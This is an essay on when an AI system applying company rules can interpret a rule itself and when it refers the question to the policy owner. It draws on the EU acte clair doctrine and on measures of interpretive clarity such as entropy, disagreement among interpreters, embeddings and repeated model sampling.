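# Measuring whether a rule is clear enough for an AI to interpret without asking

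## The acte clair test and an AI that reads company rules

Written rules rarely settle every case that comes up under them. Each time someone consults an AI system that applies an organization's rules, for instance about which gifts employees may keep, the system can either interpret the rule itself or refer the question to the policy owner, the person or body whose interpretation is authoritative. If it never refers questions, it will sometimes enforce requirements the organization never set, but referring every question would not reduce anyone's work.

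European Union law has a test for much the same choice. The highest national courts must normally refer questions about the meaning of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, but they may answer a question themselves when the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. Lawyers call this exception *acte clair*, French for "clear act". Machine-learning researchers, working on different problems, have developed measures that could play a similar role for AI, such as how much one model's answers vary across repeated attempts or how far several models disagree. Such measures could provide a clarity score, which is any number meant to express how clear a rule is in a given case. To stand in for the legal test, a score would have to meet the test's requirements, which go beyond the certainty of the court applying it.

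### The duty to refer and its three exceptions

Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs the preliminary ruling procedure. A national court with a question about EU law suspends its case, refers the question to the Court of Justice and decides the case in light of the reply. Most courts may do this if they think it necessary, but a court whose decisions nobody can appeal under national law must do it. Otherwise its reading would stand, and top courts in different countries could settle on different readings of the same provision.

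The limits of that duty go back to the Court of Justice's 1982 judgment in *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (*CILFIT*). Wool importers had challenged Italy's health inspection levy on imported wool, relying on a European regulation that barred such charges on certain animal products. The Italian Ministry of Health replied that the regulation so obviously did not cover wool that there was nothing to refer. Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation asked the Court of Justice whether its duty to refer applied only when there was reasonable doubt.

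The importers wanted a reference whenever a top court had to interpret European law, even where the meaning looked clear. The European Commission stood by its looser view, published a few years before, that courts could decide alone where the answer was "obvious to any lawyer with a modicum of experience". Denmark's government reported that Danish courts already worked this way. The judges in Luxembourg chose a position between the two and allowed three exceptions.

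A top court need not refer an irrelevant question, meaning one whose answer could not change the outcome of the case. It also need not refer a point that the Court of Justice has already resolved, even if the earlier case was not quite the same. Lawyers call this *acte éclairé*. The third exception, acte clair, has two parts. The correct application of EU law must be "so obvious as to leave no scope for any reasonable doubt". Before the national court concludes that it is, it must also be convinced "that the matter is equally obvious" to the Court of Justice and to the courts of the other member states.

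The second part distinguishes the test from the Commission's. An experienced Italian lawyer might find a provision perfectly plain because Italian law uses the same word in a settled sense. That could be enough under the Commission's formula, but *CILFIT* also requires the Italian court to ask whether a Danish or German judge, with different habits of reading, would find it just as plain.

The Court of Justice added several reasons for caution in making that judgment. EU legislation exists in several equally authentic languages, so interpreting a provision involves comparing the versions. EU law also has its own terminology, and a legal concept may have a different meaning there than in national law. A court must also read each provision in context, considering its objectives and the state of the law on the date the provision applies. In the same ruling, the Court held that a party cannot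 create a duty to refer merely by asserting that a question exists, and that a court may refer a question no party has raised.

### What the Court has changed since 2021

For almost forty years, commentators could fairly ask how any court could satisfy these conditions, especially the comparison of languages. The Court returned to them in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), a dispute between two Italian businesses and Rete Ferroviaria Italiana, which operates Italy's rail network. It kept the three exceptions but adjusted what the third one requires. *Preliminary Ruling Procedure* (Galis, 2024), a set of training materials for judges and prosecutors, lists the main points.

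Some of them lighten the burden. A court no longer has to examine every language version, although it must bear in mind the differences between versions, especially those that the parties have pointed out and that prove to be real. The comparison group also narrowed from the courts of other member states in general, as the Court put it in 1982, to their courts of last instance. Most important for measuring clarity, other possible readings do not by themselves amount to a reasonable doubt. A motivated reader can find a second reading of almost any sentence, so a court could almost never decide alone if every such reading counted.

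Other parts of the judgment make it harder for a top court to decline to refer. Where national courts have reached diverging results, the top court must be particularly vigilant before it finds no reasonable doubt. The Court did not go as far as Advocate General Michal Bobek, who had proposed building the test around such divergences. A top court that declines to refer must also give reasons, showing in its decision which of the three exceptions it relies on.

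In its order of 27 April 2023 in case C-495/22, *Ministero della Giustizia (Competition for notarial posts)* (2023), the Court of Justice addressed how a court in Rome, for example, can show that a matter would be obvious to a court in Helsinki. As Galis reports it, the national court must be convinced, after an assessment that takes the known difficulties of EU law into account, that the matter would be just as obvious to the other top courts and the Court of Justice. It does not have to prove in detail that they would interpret the provision in the same way.

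The two most recent leading judgments concern courts that wanted to decline to refer a question to the Court of Justice without giving reasons. In the Court of Justice's *KUBERA, trgovanje s hrano in pijačo, d.o.o. v Republika Slovenija* (2024), a Slovenian trading company had bought 87,600 cans of Red Bull in Türkiye and shipped them to the port of Koper, where customs officials detained them to protect Red Bull's intellectual property rights. The company wanted to know whether the EU regulation on such detentions applied to goods made by the rights holder itself. But Slovenia's Supreme Court hears only appeals that it has agreed to hear, and national law let it reject an application to appeal with only a general statement that the conditions were not met.

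The Court of Justice held that the Supreme Court cannot use this filter to avoid the duty to refer. Before refusing leave to appeal, the Supreme Court must assess whether it has to refer the question of EU law, and if it does not, it must give the reason in its decision. The Court of Justice was concerned that, because a refusal ends the case, the lower court's reading could prevail in Slovenia without anyone having checked whether the question had to be referred.

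*Remling*, decided in March 2026, raised the same issue on a larger scale. The Dutch authorities had refused a residence permit to a Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children because he already held a permit in Spain. The Dutch Council of State thought that existing case law answered his question of EU law. It proposed to dismiss the appeal with a standard formula that included the sentence "There is no need to give further reasons for this finding." Its immigration chamber had delivered 11,047 judgments on the merits between 2020 and 2023, 85% of them in this summary form. The Council told the EU Court of Justice that explaining every refusal to refer a question would take too much time.

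Under the Court of Justice's *Remling* (2026), a top court may still write briefly, but it must give specific and concrete reasons why one of the exceptions to the duty to refer applies, unless the appeal fails on purely procedural grounds. It may adopt the lower court's reasons if they already cover the point. The duty to give reasons arises whenever a party relies on EU law, whether or not that party has asked for a reference, and it extends to points of EU law that the court can or must raise on its own initiative.

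How much the national court has to write depends on the exception. A few words are generally enough for an irrelevant question, and a citation may be enough where the Court of Justice has already answered a materially identical one. Acte clair generally requires more, because the national court must indicate why it is convinced that the matter would be equally obvious to the other top courts and to the Court of Justice, given the peculiarities of EU law and the risk that courts will diverge. Here the Court of Justice, sitting as a Grand Chamber, repeated the limit from the 2023 order that the national court need not show in detail that the others would reach the same interpretation.

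Opinions differ on how much this changes. Hilpold (2026), in *Per Aspera ad Astra*, expects that top courts will now find it somewhat harder to refuse a reference, but notes that the *CILFIT* criteria are unchanged and far more complex to apply than they look. In its discussion of the Slovenian case, *Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral under Article 267(3)* warns that a rigorous duty to give reasons threatens effective decision-making in the highest courts. That worry is understandable, because adding a sentence or two to each of some nine thousand Dutch summary judgments is real work, although the sliding scale in *Remling* keeps the work small in easy cases.

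Judges can also err in the other direction by referring questions they consider settled. In *Centro Petroli Roma*, which appears in the Court of Justice's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), Italy's Council of State believed that the national rules at issue complied with EU law. It still referred the case, for the second time. Under an Italian law, its judges might have been personally liable for refusing. The Court replied that personal liability is for exceptional cases, such as a serious violation of the law or arbitrary conduct, and that judges who explain a refusal do not incur it merely for refusing. However, PwC Deutschland reported in *ECJ* (2026) that two judgments of 8 September 2026 confirm that a wrongful failure to refer can help a claimant establish the state's liability for a court decision that breaches EU law.

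### A gift rule and three cases

A hypothetical company's gift policy reads, "Employees may not accept gifts worth more than $100 from a supplier." The head of compliance owns the policy. An AI system receives three requests from employees asking whether they may accept something they have been offered.

- Case A: a supplier offers an employee a $900 watch.
- Case B: a supplier offers two $60 concert tickets, one for the employee and one for the employee's spouse.
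- Case C: a firm that is bidding for its first contract with the company offers an employee a $300 dinner. The policy owner has always treated bidders as suppliers, but the text of the rule does not mention them.

The AI system takes the place of the national court, and the policy owner takes the place of the Court of Justice. All three exceptions carry over fairly easily. In Case A, for example, someone might ask whether "worth" means the watch's shop price or its second-hand price. That is a reasonable question and could matter in another case, but here it is irrelevant unless the watch would lose almost nine-tenths of its value on leaving the shop, so the system has no reason to ask the policy owner.

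Adapted to this setting, the acte clair exception would let the system apply its own reading of a rule only if that reading leaves no reasonable doubt. The system must also have good grounds to conclude that the reading would be equally obvious to the policy owner and to other competent interpreters, whether people or models. Case A passes because a watch is a gift, $900 is more than $100 and the giver is a supplier. It is hard to imagine a competent reader doubting any of these steps.

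Case B does not pass the test because the text leaves open whether the spouse's ticket counts as something the employee has accepted, and whether gifts that arrive together count as one. If both answers are yes, the gift is worth $120 and the rule forbids it. The other three combinations of answers keep the employee under the limit, but that is not evidence that the rule permits the tickets, since a policy owner worried about suppliers splitting their gifts might well answer yes to both. An honest interpreter should recognize the doubt and refer the question.

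Case C is the difficult one. If the system has access to the policy owner's earlier decisions, this is acte éclairé, because the authoritative interpreter has already ruled, and the system can forbid the dinner and cite the ruling. Without that access, the system has only the text, and in ordinary English a firm that has supplied nothing yet is not a supplier. (This assumes that the company treats meals as gifts.) Many careful readers would agree, perhaps with little hesitation, that the rule does not apply, and they would be wrong about what the policy owner has decided.

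The warnings in *CILFIT* offer some protection against this mistake. "Supplier" may have its own meaning inside the company, just as a word in an EU regulation may not mean what it means in national law. An interpreter who considers the rule's purpose would also notice that a firm trying to win a contract has at least as much reason to buy goodwill as one that already has a contract. Neither point proves that bidders are suppliers, but together they should create a reasonable doubt, so the AI should ask the policy owner.

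The duty to give reasons also carries over directly to the AI. A log entry of "the rule is clear" would fail under *Remling*, as the Dutch formula did, and so would an entry containing only a clarity score of 0.97. The system would have to record which exception it relied on and why its reading would look obvious to others, which takes one sentence in Case A. It would also have to notice the problem in Case B even if the employee asked only whether $60 was under the limit, because under EU law a court must consider a reference whether or not anyone requests one.

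### Where the parallel is weak

The strict test applies only to courts of last instance, and whether an AI system resembles one depends on how the company uses it. If a manager reviews each answer before anyone acts on it, the system is closer to a lower court, which may refer a question but does not have to. If employees act on its answers without review, its reading is final in practice, so it resembles a court of last instance.

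A larger difficulty is that a company has no courts of equal standing. When an Italian court asks what would be obvious elsewhere, it can consider real courts with their own judges and published decisions. The gift rule has one policy owner and various managers, lawyers and employees, none of whom can give a binding reading. Several copies of the same model are not separate courts either. Whoever builds the system must therefore decide whose view counts, and that choice can determine the result. For example, long-serving purchasing staff may find it obvious that the dinner in Case C is forbidden, while new employees may find it just as obvious that it is allowed.

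Referral also serves a different purpose when there are no other courts. In *CILFIT* the Court was chiefly concerned with divergence between countries. That danger is smaller when one AI system answers every employee, because it can read a rule uniformly without asking anybody. The system could still settle into a practice that departs from the correct interpretation, which is the danger the Court stressed in *Kubera* and *Remling*. If it wrongly reads "supplier" to exclude bidders, it will do so every time and allow every bidder's dinner.

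The policy owner can rewrite the rule, whereas the Court of Justice interprets legislation that other institutions enact and cannot amend it. A head of compliance who receives the question in Case B may reply that the two tickets count together because the rule has always meant that, or because she wants it to mean that from now on. The system receives the same answer either way, but the difference matters to an employee who accepted two such tickets last month, because only the first reason makes that employee a rule-breaker. Because the policy owner can change the rule when she answers, a claim that a reading would be obvious to her is partly a prediction about a choice she has not yet made, and even a close study of the text can't fully support that prediction. The power to rewrite is also useful, because the policy owner could settle Case C for every later interpreter by adding the words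 "or a firm bidding to become one".

Finally, the two relationships differ in kind. *The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* presents the preliminary ruling procedure in the traditional way, as cooperation between courts with different functions rather than a hierarchy. A national court decides on its own responsibility whether a matter is clear, whereas an AI system has only as much discretion as the company gives it. The policy owner could order it at any time to refer every case that involves a bidder. Employees are also better placed than litigants. A party to a lawsuit has no right to a reference, which Hilpold regards as a structural limit of the EU procedure, but an employee who doubts the system's answer can usually write directly to the head of compliance. This helps only employees who know there is something to doubt, which they can't tell from an answer given without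 reasons.

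## Three meanings of clarity: private doubt, disagreement and expected agreement

People who call a rule clear may mean that they have no doubts about it, that others read it the same way, or only that they expect others to. These are separate quantities. *Private doubt* is how unsure one interpreter is of a reading. *Disagreement* is how far several interpreters' readings differ. *Expected agreement* is one interpreter's estimate of the share of other interpreters who would give the same reading.

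Private doubt, disagreement and expected agreement can differ sharply for the same rule. In Case B of the gift policy, a supplier offers an employee two $60 concert tickets, one of them for a spouse. Suppose a purchasing clerk has no private doubt that the rule allows this, because each ticket costs less than $100. Half of her colleagues are just as certain that the tickets count together, so disagreement is as high as it can be. If the question has never come up at work, she may still expect nine in ten colleagues to agree with her. She would say the rule is clear, so asking only her would not reveal the disagreement.

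### Which quantity the legal test needs

*CILFIT* requires a national court to be convinced that the matter is "equally obvious" to other courts. This is a test of expected agreement, because it concerns one interpreter's belief about other interpreters. Private doubt matters too, since the answer must leave no reasonable doubt, but a court that has no doubt of its own must still expect other courts to agree.

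Disagreement matters less, because diverging decisions only oblige a court to be more vigilant. A top court can therefore find a provision unclear before any other court has disagreed about it, and can in principle find it clear even after one has.

An "obvious" reading also requires more than matching answers. If every top court in the Union would reach the same reading after a week of hesitation, a judge could correctly expect full agreement even though the matter would not be obvious to anyone. To measure obviousness faithfully, one would have to ask how many others would give this reading *without serious doubt*.

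### Missing facts and wrong readings

Some doubt comes from missing facts rather than from the rule. If an employee writes only that a supplier has offered "a watch", an interpreter can't say whether the policy forbids it without knowing the price. The system should ask the employee rather than refer the question to the head of compliance, who doesn't know the price either.

*Measuring Clarity in Legal Text* (Choi, 2024) makes a related distinction between two reasons a judge may find a text unclear. She may lack the information to decide which interpretation is best, or the text itself may be indeterminate, in which case further research into its language will not settle the matter. Case C, the bidder's dinner, involves missing information, because an interpreter could look up the policy owner's earlier decisions. In Case B, the text may be indeterminate, with nothing to look up that would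 settle its meaning.

Private doubt and disagreement need different remedies. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier procedure, Judgment Sieve, which measures an individual's uncertainty separately from divergence between people. Giving people more context reduced the uncertainty, and letting them deliberate reduced the divergence. Applying one remedy to everything tended to improve one and worsen the other. The facts should therefore be settled before a rule's clarity is scored. Otherwise the score will mix doubt about the price of a watch with doubt about the meaning of "gift".

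The three quantities also don't show whether a reading is correct. If every employee confidently misread "supplier" in Case C in the same way, and expected the others to do so, there would be no private doubt, no disagreement and total expected agreement.

### Two formulas for a yes/no reading

Take a question with two possible readings, such as "Does the rule forbid this gift?" Each interpreter has some probability *x* of answering yes, and *m* is the mean of those probabilities across the panel, the set of models or simulated interpreters that each read the case. (The arithmetic is the same for people.) One common measure of spread is entropy:

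H = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂ (1 − m)

Entropy is 0 when *m* is 0 or 1 and is highest, at 1, when *m* is 0.5. Entropy computed from a single interpreter's *x* instead of *m* measures that interpreter's private doubt.

The other measure starts from a small thought experiment. Pick two interpreters at random, independently of each other, and take one answer from each. The chance that the answers conflict is *m*(1 − *m*) for yes-then-no plus the same again for no-then-yes, or 2*m*(1 − *m*) in total. This can't exceed one half, so doubling it gives a score that runs from 0 to 1:

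normalized conflict = 4m(1 − m)

Dong and colleagues use this formula in DELTA, their measure of how ambiguous a policy is. Its main attraction is that it splits exactly into two parts:

4m(1 − m) = 4 × the mean of x(1 − x) + 4 × the variance of x

The mean of *x*(1 − *x*) equals *m* minus the mean of *x*², and *m*(1 − *m*) equals *m* minus *m*². The second exceeds the first by the mean of *x*² minus *m*², which is the variance of *x*. The mean of *x*(1 − *x*) measures doubt within interpreters, because it reflects how often each would contradict their own answer if asked afresh. The variance measures the difference between interpreters. Entropy can be split in a similar way. Subtracting the average of the interpreters' own entropies from the entropy of *m* leaves the part that comes from differences between them.

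Four panels show why the split is worth having.

| Panel | m | Normalized conflict | Doubt within | Difference between | Entropy of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 95% at 1, 5% at 0 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

A panel scores 1 whether all its interpreters are at 0.5 or half are at 0 and half at 1. In the first case, none of them thinks the text settles the question. In the second, all of them think it does, but half must be mistaken about the answer it gives. An AI system that shared the views of one half of the divided panel would have to consult others to discover the problem, because it would find no doubt when it examined its own confidence.

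People divide in this way even over ordinary words such as "lie". *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) describes an experiment by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay about a man who calls in sick so that he can go to a championship game, and then turns out to be really ill. Asked whether he had lied, 67 participants gave an average of 4.61 on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 7 (certainly), close to the midpoint, which meant "not sure". But only 12% were unable to decide, while 57% said he had lied and 31% said he had not.

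If all interpreters give the same reading a probability of 0.6 and each reports only the more likely reading, the vote is unanimous and its entropy is zero, even though each gives the opposite reading a probability of 0.4. A national court with that much doubt could hardly say that no reasonable doubt remained. A system that collects only final answers cannot include this doubt in its score.

In the last panel, 5% of interpreters dissent and two random answers conflict 9.5% of the time, so its score of 0.19 should not be read as the share who disagree. A panel with everyone at 0.95 would also score 0.19, even though everyone there leans the same way and nobody is quite sure. The difference matters when deciding how to handle the doubt. A lone dissenter may have misread the case, or may be the only one who remembers how the company has applied the rule. Other possible readings do not by themselves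 defeat acte clair, so a 5% dissent need not force a referral, but somebody has to look at the dissenter's reasons before dismissing them.

Neither formula includes expected agreement. Measuring it requires also asking each interpreter what the others would say, and researchers have found that the wording of that question makes a considerable difference.

### Policy preferences and the word "ambiguous"

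In *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) asked whether calling a text ambiguous means that the reader is unsure what it means or that ordinary readers would be likely to disagree. They gave nearly 1,000 law students statutes, each with facts it might apply to. In some versions of the question, they asked whether the statute was ambiguous, or whether two different readings were both plausible. In another, they asked whether ordinary readers of English would agree about its meaning.

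One of their cases concerned a federal law that set a five-year minimum sentence for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant had sprayed the drug onto blotter paper. The LSD weighed 50 milligrams alone and five grams with the paper, so the sentence depended on whether the paper counted.

When students judged ambiguity directly, their policy preferences strongly biased their answers. Asking them about ordinary readers did not produce this bias. Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that people treat "is it ambiguous?" as a question about how strongly they favor one reading, which their wishes easily influence, while a question about ordinary readers makes them consider views other than their own. The question about ordinary readers measured expected agreement, since each student answered on behalf of imagined readers. Measuring disagreement would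 have required comparing the students' own readings.

Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) reports two objections. The legal scholar William Eskridge thought that repeatedly asking which reading was "better" invited students to say what the law ought to be. If so, the survey itself caused part of the bias. Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that judges read clauses in context. Unlike the students, the judges in the LSD case knew that the statute distinguished pure from diluted PCP but counted the whole mixture for other drugs, which implied that the weight of the paper carrying the LSD counted.

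Easterbrook added that, even with this context, every judge on his appeals court and every Supreme Court justice considered the statute ambiguous, though they disagreed about how to resolve it. He was surprised that so many first-year students found the text clear. Litigation and Trial argues that law schools teach students to see several readings of a statute, and that these students had barely begun to learn that skill. This is a problem for any measure based on private doubt, because an interpreter who is bad at spotting alternative readings will report very little doubt.

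A follow-up study, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011), examined how people interpret legal texts rather than whether they judge them ambiguous. It surveyed over 1,500 law students, most in their first semester. One case concerned whether a drug dealer who offers to trade his gun for cocaine "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug offense. The students first said which outcome they preferred as policy, regardless of the text, and then interpreted the text, setting their preferences aside. Depending on the version, they chose the reading that best fit the ordinary meaning, the one ordinary readers would choose, or the one that best fit the drafters' intent.

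Preferences affected all of these answers, but they had less influence when the question was about ordinary readers. The researchers found no comparable reduction when they asked some students to predict which reading a court would prefer. Those students tended to predict that courts would choose the reading they themselves wanted.

That result casts doubt on the *CILFIT* test, which requires a judge to consider other courts but not ordinary readers. It casts equal doubt on having an AI system predict what the head of compliance would decide. The participants were law students rather than judges, and predicting the outcome of a case is not quite the same as judging whether others would find it obvious. Still, the evidence suggests that considering other people's views removes bias only when they are the views of certain people. A system could separately predict how an ordinary employee would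 understand the rule and what the policy owner would decide, and treat a difference as a reason to refer the question.

### How many others agree

Even an unbiased question can produce a wrong estimate, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their view. Psychologists call this *false consensus bias*. Solan and colleagues tested for it in insurance disputes of a kind that had divided American courts.

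The researchers recruited 120 people from a concession stand line in a busy park and gave each person one of two stories. In one, workers who tested sandblasting equipment inhaled contaminated sand and developed a lung disease, and participants had to say whether pollution had caused the harm. In the other, a ski lodge's dynamite blast shook and damaged a neighboring house, and participants had to say whether the cause was "earth movement". They could answer yes, no or can't decide, and then estimated how many of 100 people would agree with them. For half of the participants, a yes meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer did not, but this made no significant difference to the answers. The researchers then gave the stories to 64 state and federal judges, who estimated agreement among other judges as well as laypeople.

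| Group and story | Reading | Share who gave it | Average share they expected to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| | Can't decide | 13.3% | 38.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| | Can't decide | 20.0% | 36.5% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| | Can't decide | 27.3% | 77.2% |
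| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| | Can't decide | 6.5% | 79.0% |

Laypeople overestimated agreement by an average of 19 percentage points in the pollution story and 24 in the earth movement story. Judges overestimated agreement among judges by 26 and 15 points respectively. Whichever answer they gave, judges expected between 69% and 79% of their colleagues to share it, while the true share ranged from 6.5% to 71%. The judges who said no to earth movement were about right, largely because they were in the majority. Some of the judges' groups were tiny (only two judges were undecided about earth movement), so the figures for individual groups should be treated with caution.

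These estimates would not have misled a judge who applied acte clair literally. The average judge in this study expected 70 colleagues in 100 to agree, well short of thinking the matter equally obvious to all of them, and so should have referred the question. The greater risk is that nobody asks for an estimate, and people rely on their own confidence without considering how many others would disagree. Of the 60 laypeople who read the pollution story, 54 were at least moderately confident in their answers, as were most of the judges. Warning people about the bias may not help much. In an earlier experiment by Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement, which Solan and colleagues describe, participants who had learned about false consensus still showed it.

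A larger replication supports the main finding. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, recruited 1,380 people and wrote 46 sets of insurance claims, each with one version meant to be covered, one meant not to be covered and one meant to be controversial. On the controversial claims, people overestimated agreement by about 15 points. They gave higher estimates for more popular answers, but the estimates rose by only about 2 points for every 10 points of real agreement. In some cases where nearly everyone agreed, people slightly underestimated the agreement.

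The researchers found they had made the same mistake. They had written one version of each claim to fall plainly outside the policy, yet only 72% of answers rejected those claims. They also asked a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to estimate how many of 100 English speakers would consider each claim covered. It answered 90 in 64% of cases and 80 in another 34%, and its estimates accounted for only 19% of the variation in people's answers. Giving it nine worked examples raised that to 33%. The model is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it compares a model's estimate of agreement with a count of real readers' answers. A company could do the same with its gift policy and a few dozen employees.

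Solan and colleagues conclude that judges should treat disagreement among themselves as better evidence of ambiguity than any one judge's confidence. American courts have disagreed about this. In 1934 an Ohio appeals court held that conflicting readings by courts in numerous jurisdictions established that an insurance clause was ambiguous. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected that argument in another insurance case governed by Ohio law and applied language that it found plain.

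The federal court has a point. Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, argues that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity, which by the usual legal definition requires more than one *reasonable* interpretation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?* suggests that judges should take account of other judges' votes only when those judges share relevant parts of their interpretive framework. A judge who follows the literal text and a judge who follows its purpose may disagree because they are answering different questions. The same could happen in a panel of simulated interpreters if the designer tells some to read literally and others to consider the rule's aim, and their disagreement would then partly reflect those instructions. But disagreement among competent interpreters who are answering the same question is a good reason to reconsider whether the rule is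 clear, and Solan and colleagues' results show how easily a confident judge could miss such disagreement.

### Scoring the words instead of the readers

Choi uses word embeddings rather than asking interpreters. An embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm learns from how people use the word in a large collection of text, or corpus. Words used in similar ways have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score near 1 means that the words are used very similarly.

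The method suits disputes about whether something belongs to a category, such as whether a canoe is a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Tobia (2024) explains in his reply, *Algorithmic Interpretation*, that Choi's scores for closeness to "vehicle" are 0.794 for "car" and 0.095 for "crutches". Both cases are clear, the first as a vehicle and the second as not one, and doubtful cases score somewhere in between. Choi concludes that real legal disputes often fall in this uncertain range and that the scores vary substantially between corpora.

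Choi also compared his scores for 14 items with a survey in which people said whether each was a vehicle. The correlation was high, at 0.857, but a good ranking does not show where doubt begins. In the survey, 97% called a truck a vehicle and 45% called a canoe one. Treating those shares as *m* gives a normalized conflict of 0.12 for the truck and 0.99 for the canoe. Their cosine similarities were 0.688 and 0.199, and it takes a survey of readers to learn that the canoe's 0.199 corresponds to a nearly even split.

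Tobia's main objection is that the method compares words without their context. A rule against "skateboards, scooters, or any other vehicles" covers bicycles more clearly than one against "cars, trucks, and other vehicles", but the similarity between "bicycle" and "vehicle" is the same in both. He also found odd rankings with a public calculator trained on Wikipedia. It rated "magenta" as closer to "color" (0.452) than "red" was (0.286), and "dog" as much closer to "animal" than "bear" was. Anyone using the method must also choose a corpus, an embedding, the words to compare and a cutoff, which gives them many ways to reach the answer they prefer.

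He does accept that the article is useful as criticism. If large and reputable corpora give different results for the same word, judges who assume that it has a single ordinary meaning have less support for that assumption than they think. For company rules, too, the method seems useful only for raising doubts. A similarity score for "bidder" and "supplier" might alert a system that the words are close enough to check, but the score would be the same whether or not the company treats bidders as suppliers. In the concert tickets case, there is no pair of words to compare, because the doubt is about whether to add two gifts together.

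## Asking one model many times

A language model can read a whole rule together with the facts of a case, so it can address the doubt in Case B about whether two concert tickets count as one gift, which a word-similarity score cannot. It can also answer the same question any number of times. A developer who wants a clarity score from a single model can repeat the question word for word, read the probabilities the model computes for each answer, ask the model how confident it is, or reword the question. Each method captures a form of private doubt, but the methods can give quite different results for the same model and rule.

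### Counting repeated answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers.

In *self-consistency*, the developer puts the case to the model many times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and takes the most common answer. The technique began as a way to answer more problems correctly, such as those in arithmetic. To score a rule's clarity, the developer can use the share of answers that match the most common one.

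Suppose a system asks a model about Case B 20 times. The model answers 13 times that the rule forbids the tickets and seven times that it allows them, so the share of "forbidden" answers is 0.65 and the entropy is 0.93. With only 20 samples, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.43 and 0.82, so "forbidden" may not be the model's more common answer.

Counting is harder when the model writes a paragraph instead of a yes or no, because ten paragraphs will almost never match word for word. *Semantic entropy* deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before computing their spread. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a second model can check. The score is then

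H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all groups. Ten differently worded answers have an entropy of 3.32 if each counts as different. If six of them forbid the tickets, three allow them and one says that the rule is unclear, the entropy of the three groups is 1.30.

Someone still has to decide which answers have the same meaning. Two answers might both forbid the tickets, one because the prices add up to $120 and the other because the supplier seems to be splitting a gift. They agree about what the employee may do, but a system that must record its reasons would have to choose between them. Answers saying the rule is unclear need separate treatment. If the model answered all ten times that only the policy owner could settle Case B, the answers would form a single group with an entropy of zero, the same score as ten correct answers about the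 $900 watch. A system should treat such answers as grounds to refer the question, whatever the score.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

A developer who can see the token probabilities may not need to sample. If the prompt calls for a yes or no, a single query gives the probability of each as the first token of the answer, which thousands of samples would only approximate. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) did this for disputed insurance claims in *Prompting from the bench*, adding together the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES".

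*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, a 2025 manuscript by Choi, who proposed the word-embedding scores, argues for using these probabilities. Scher's *Beyond Words* (2025) explains the reasoning. The spread of a model's written answers depends on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. With two possible answers, a temperature of *T* raises the odds between them to the power 1/*T*. The table shows the effect on a model that gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1.

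| Temperature | Odds of "forbidden" | Share of samples | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.92 |

The rule, the case and the model are the same in every row, so an entropy score means little unless the temperature is reported with it. Scher goes further and calls the variation in written answers an artifact of the temperature setting. That is a little too strong, because at a temperature of 1 the samples follow the model's own probabilities, so the share of samples that give an answer is a fair estimate of that answer's probability.

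Sampling also has an advantage with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning just before it. One line of reasoning about the tickets might lead to "forbidden" with a probability of 0.99, and another to "allowed" with the same probability. A developer who looked only at the final token of one answer would see near-certainty in either case and miss the disagreement.

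Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't resolve doubt about what a rule means. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of models that grade machine-written text, found low agreement between a model's ratings from one run to the next, even with an identical prompt. Turning sampling off made the ratings repeatable, but they then agreed less well with human judgments. Grading text is a different task from reading rules, but consistency at temperature zero is still not evidence that a company's gift policy is clear.

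A token probability is also not quite a degree of confidence. Purushothama and colleagues treat it as the probability that the model will produce a certain word and caution against reading more into it. On the same 138 claims, GPT-4's probabilities for "covered" ranged from 0 to 1, while the smaller Ministral-8B's never rose much above 0.59. No single cutoff would work for both models, because 0.59 is near the middle of GPT-4's range and near the top of Ministral's.

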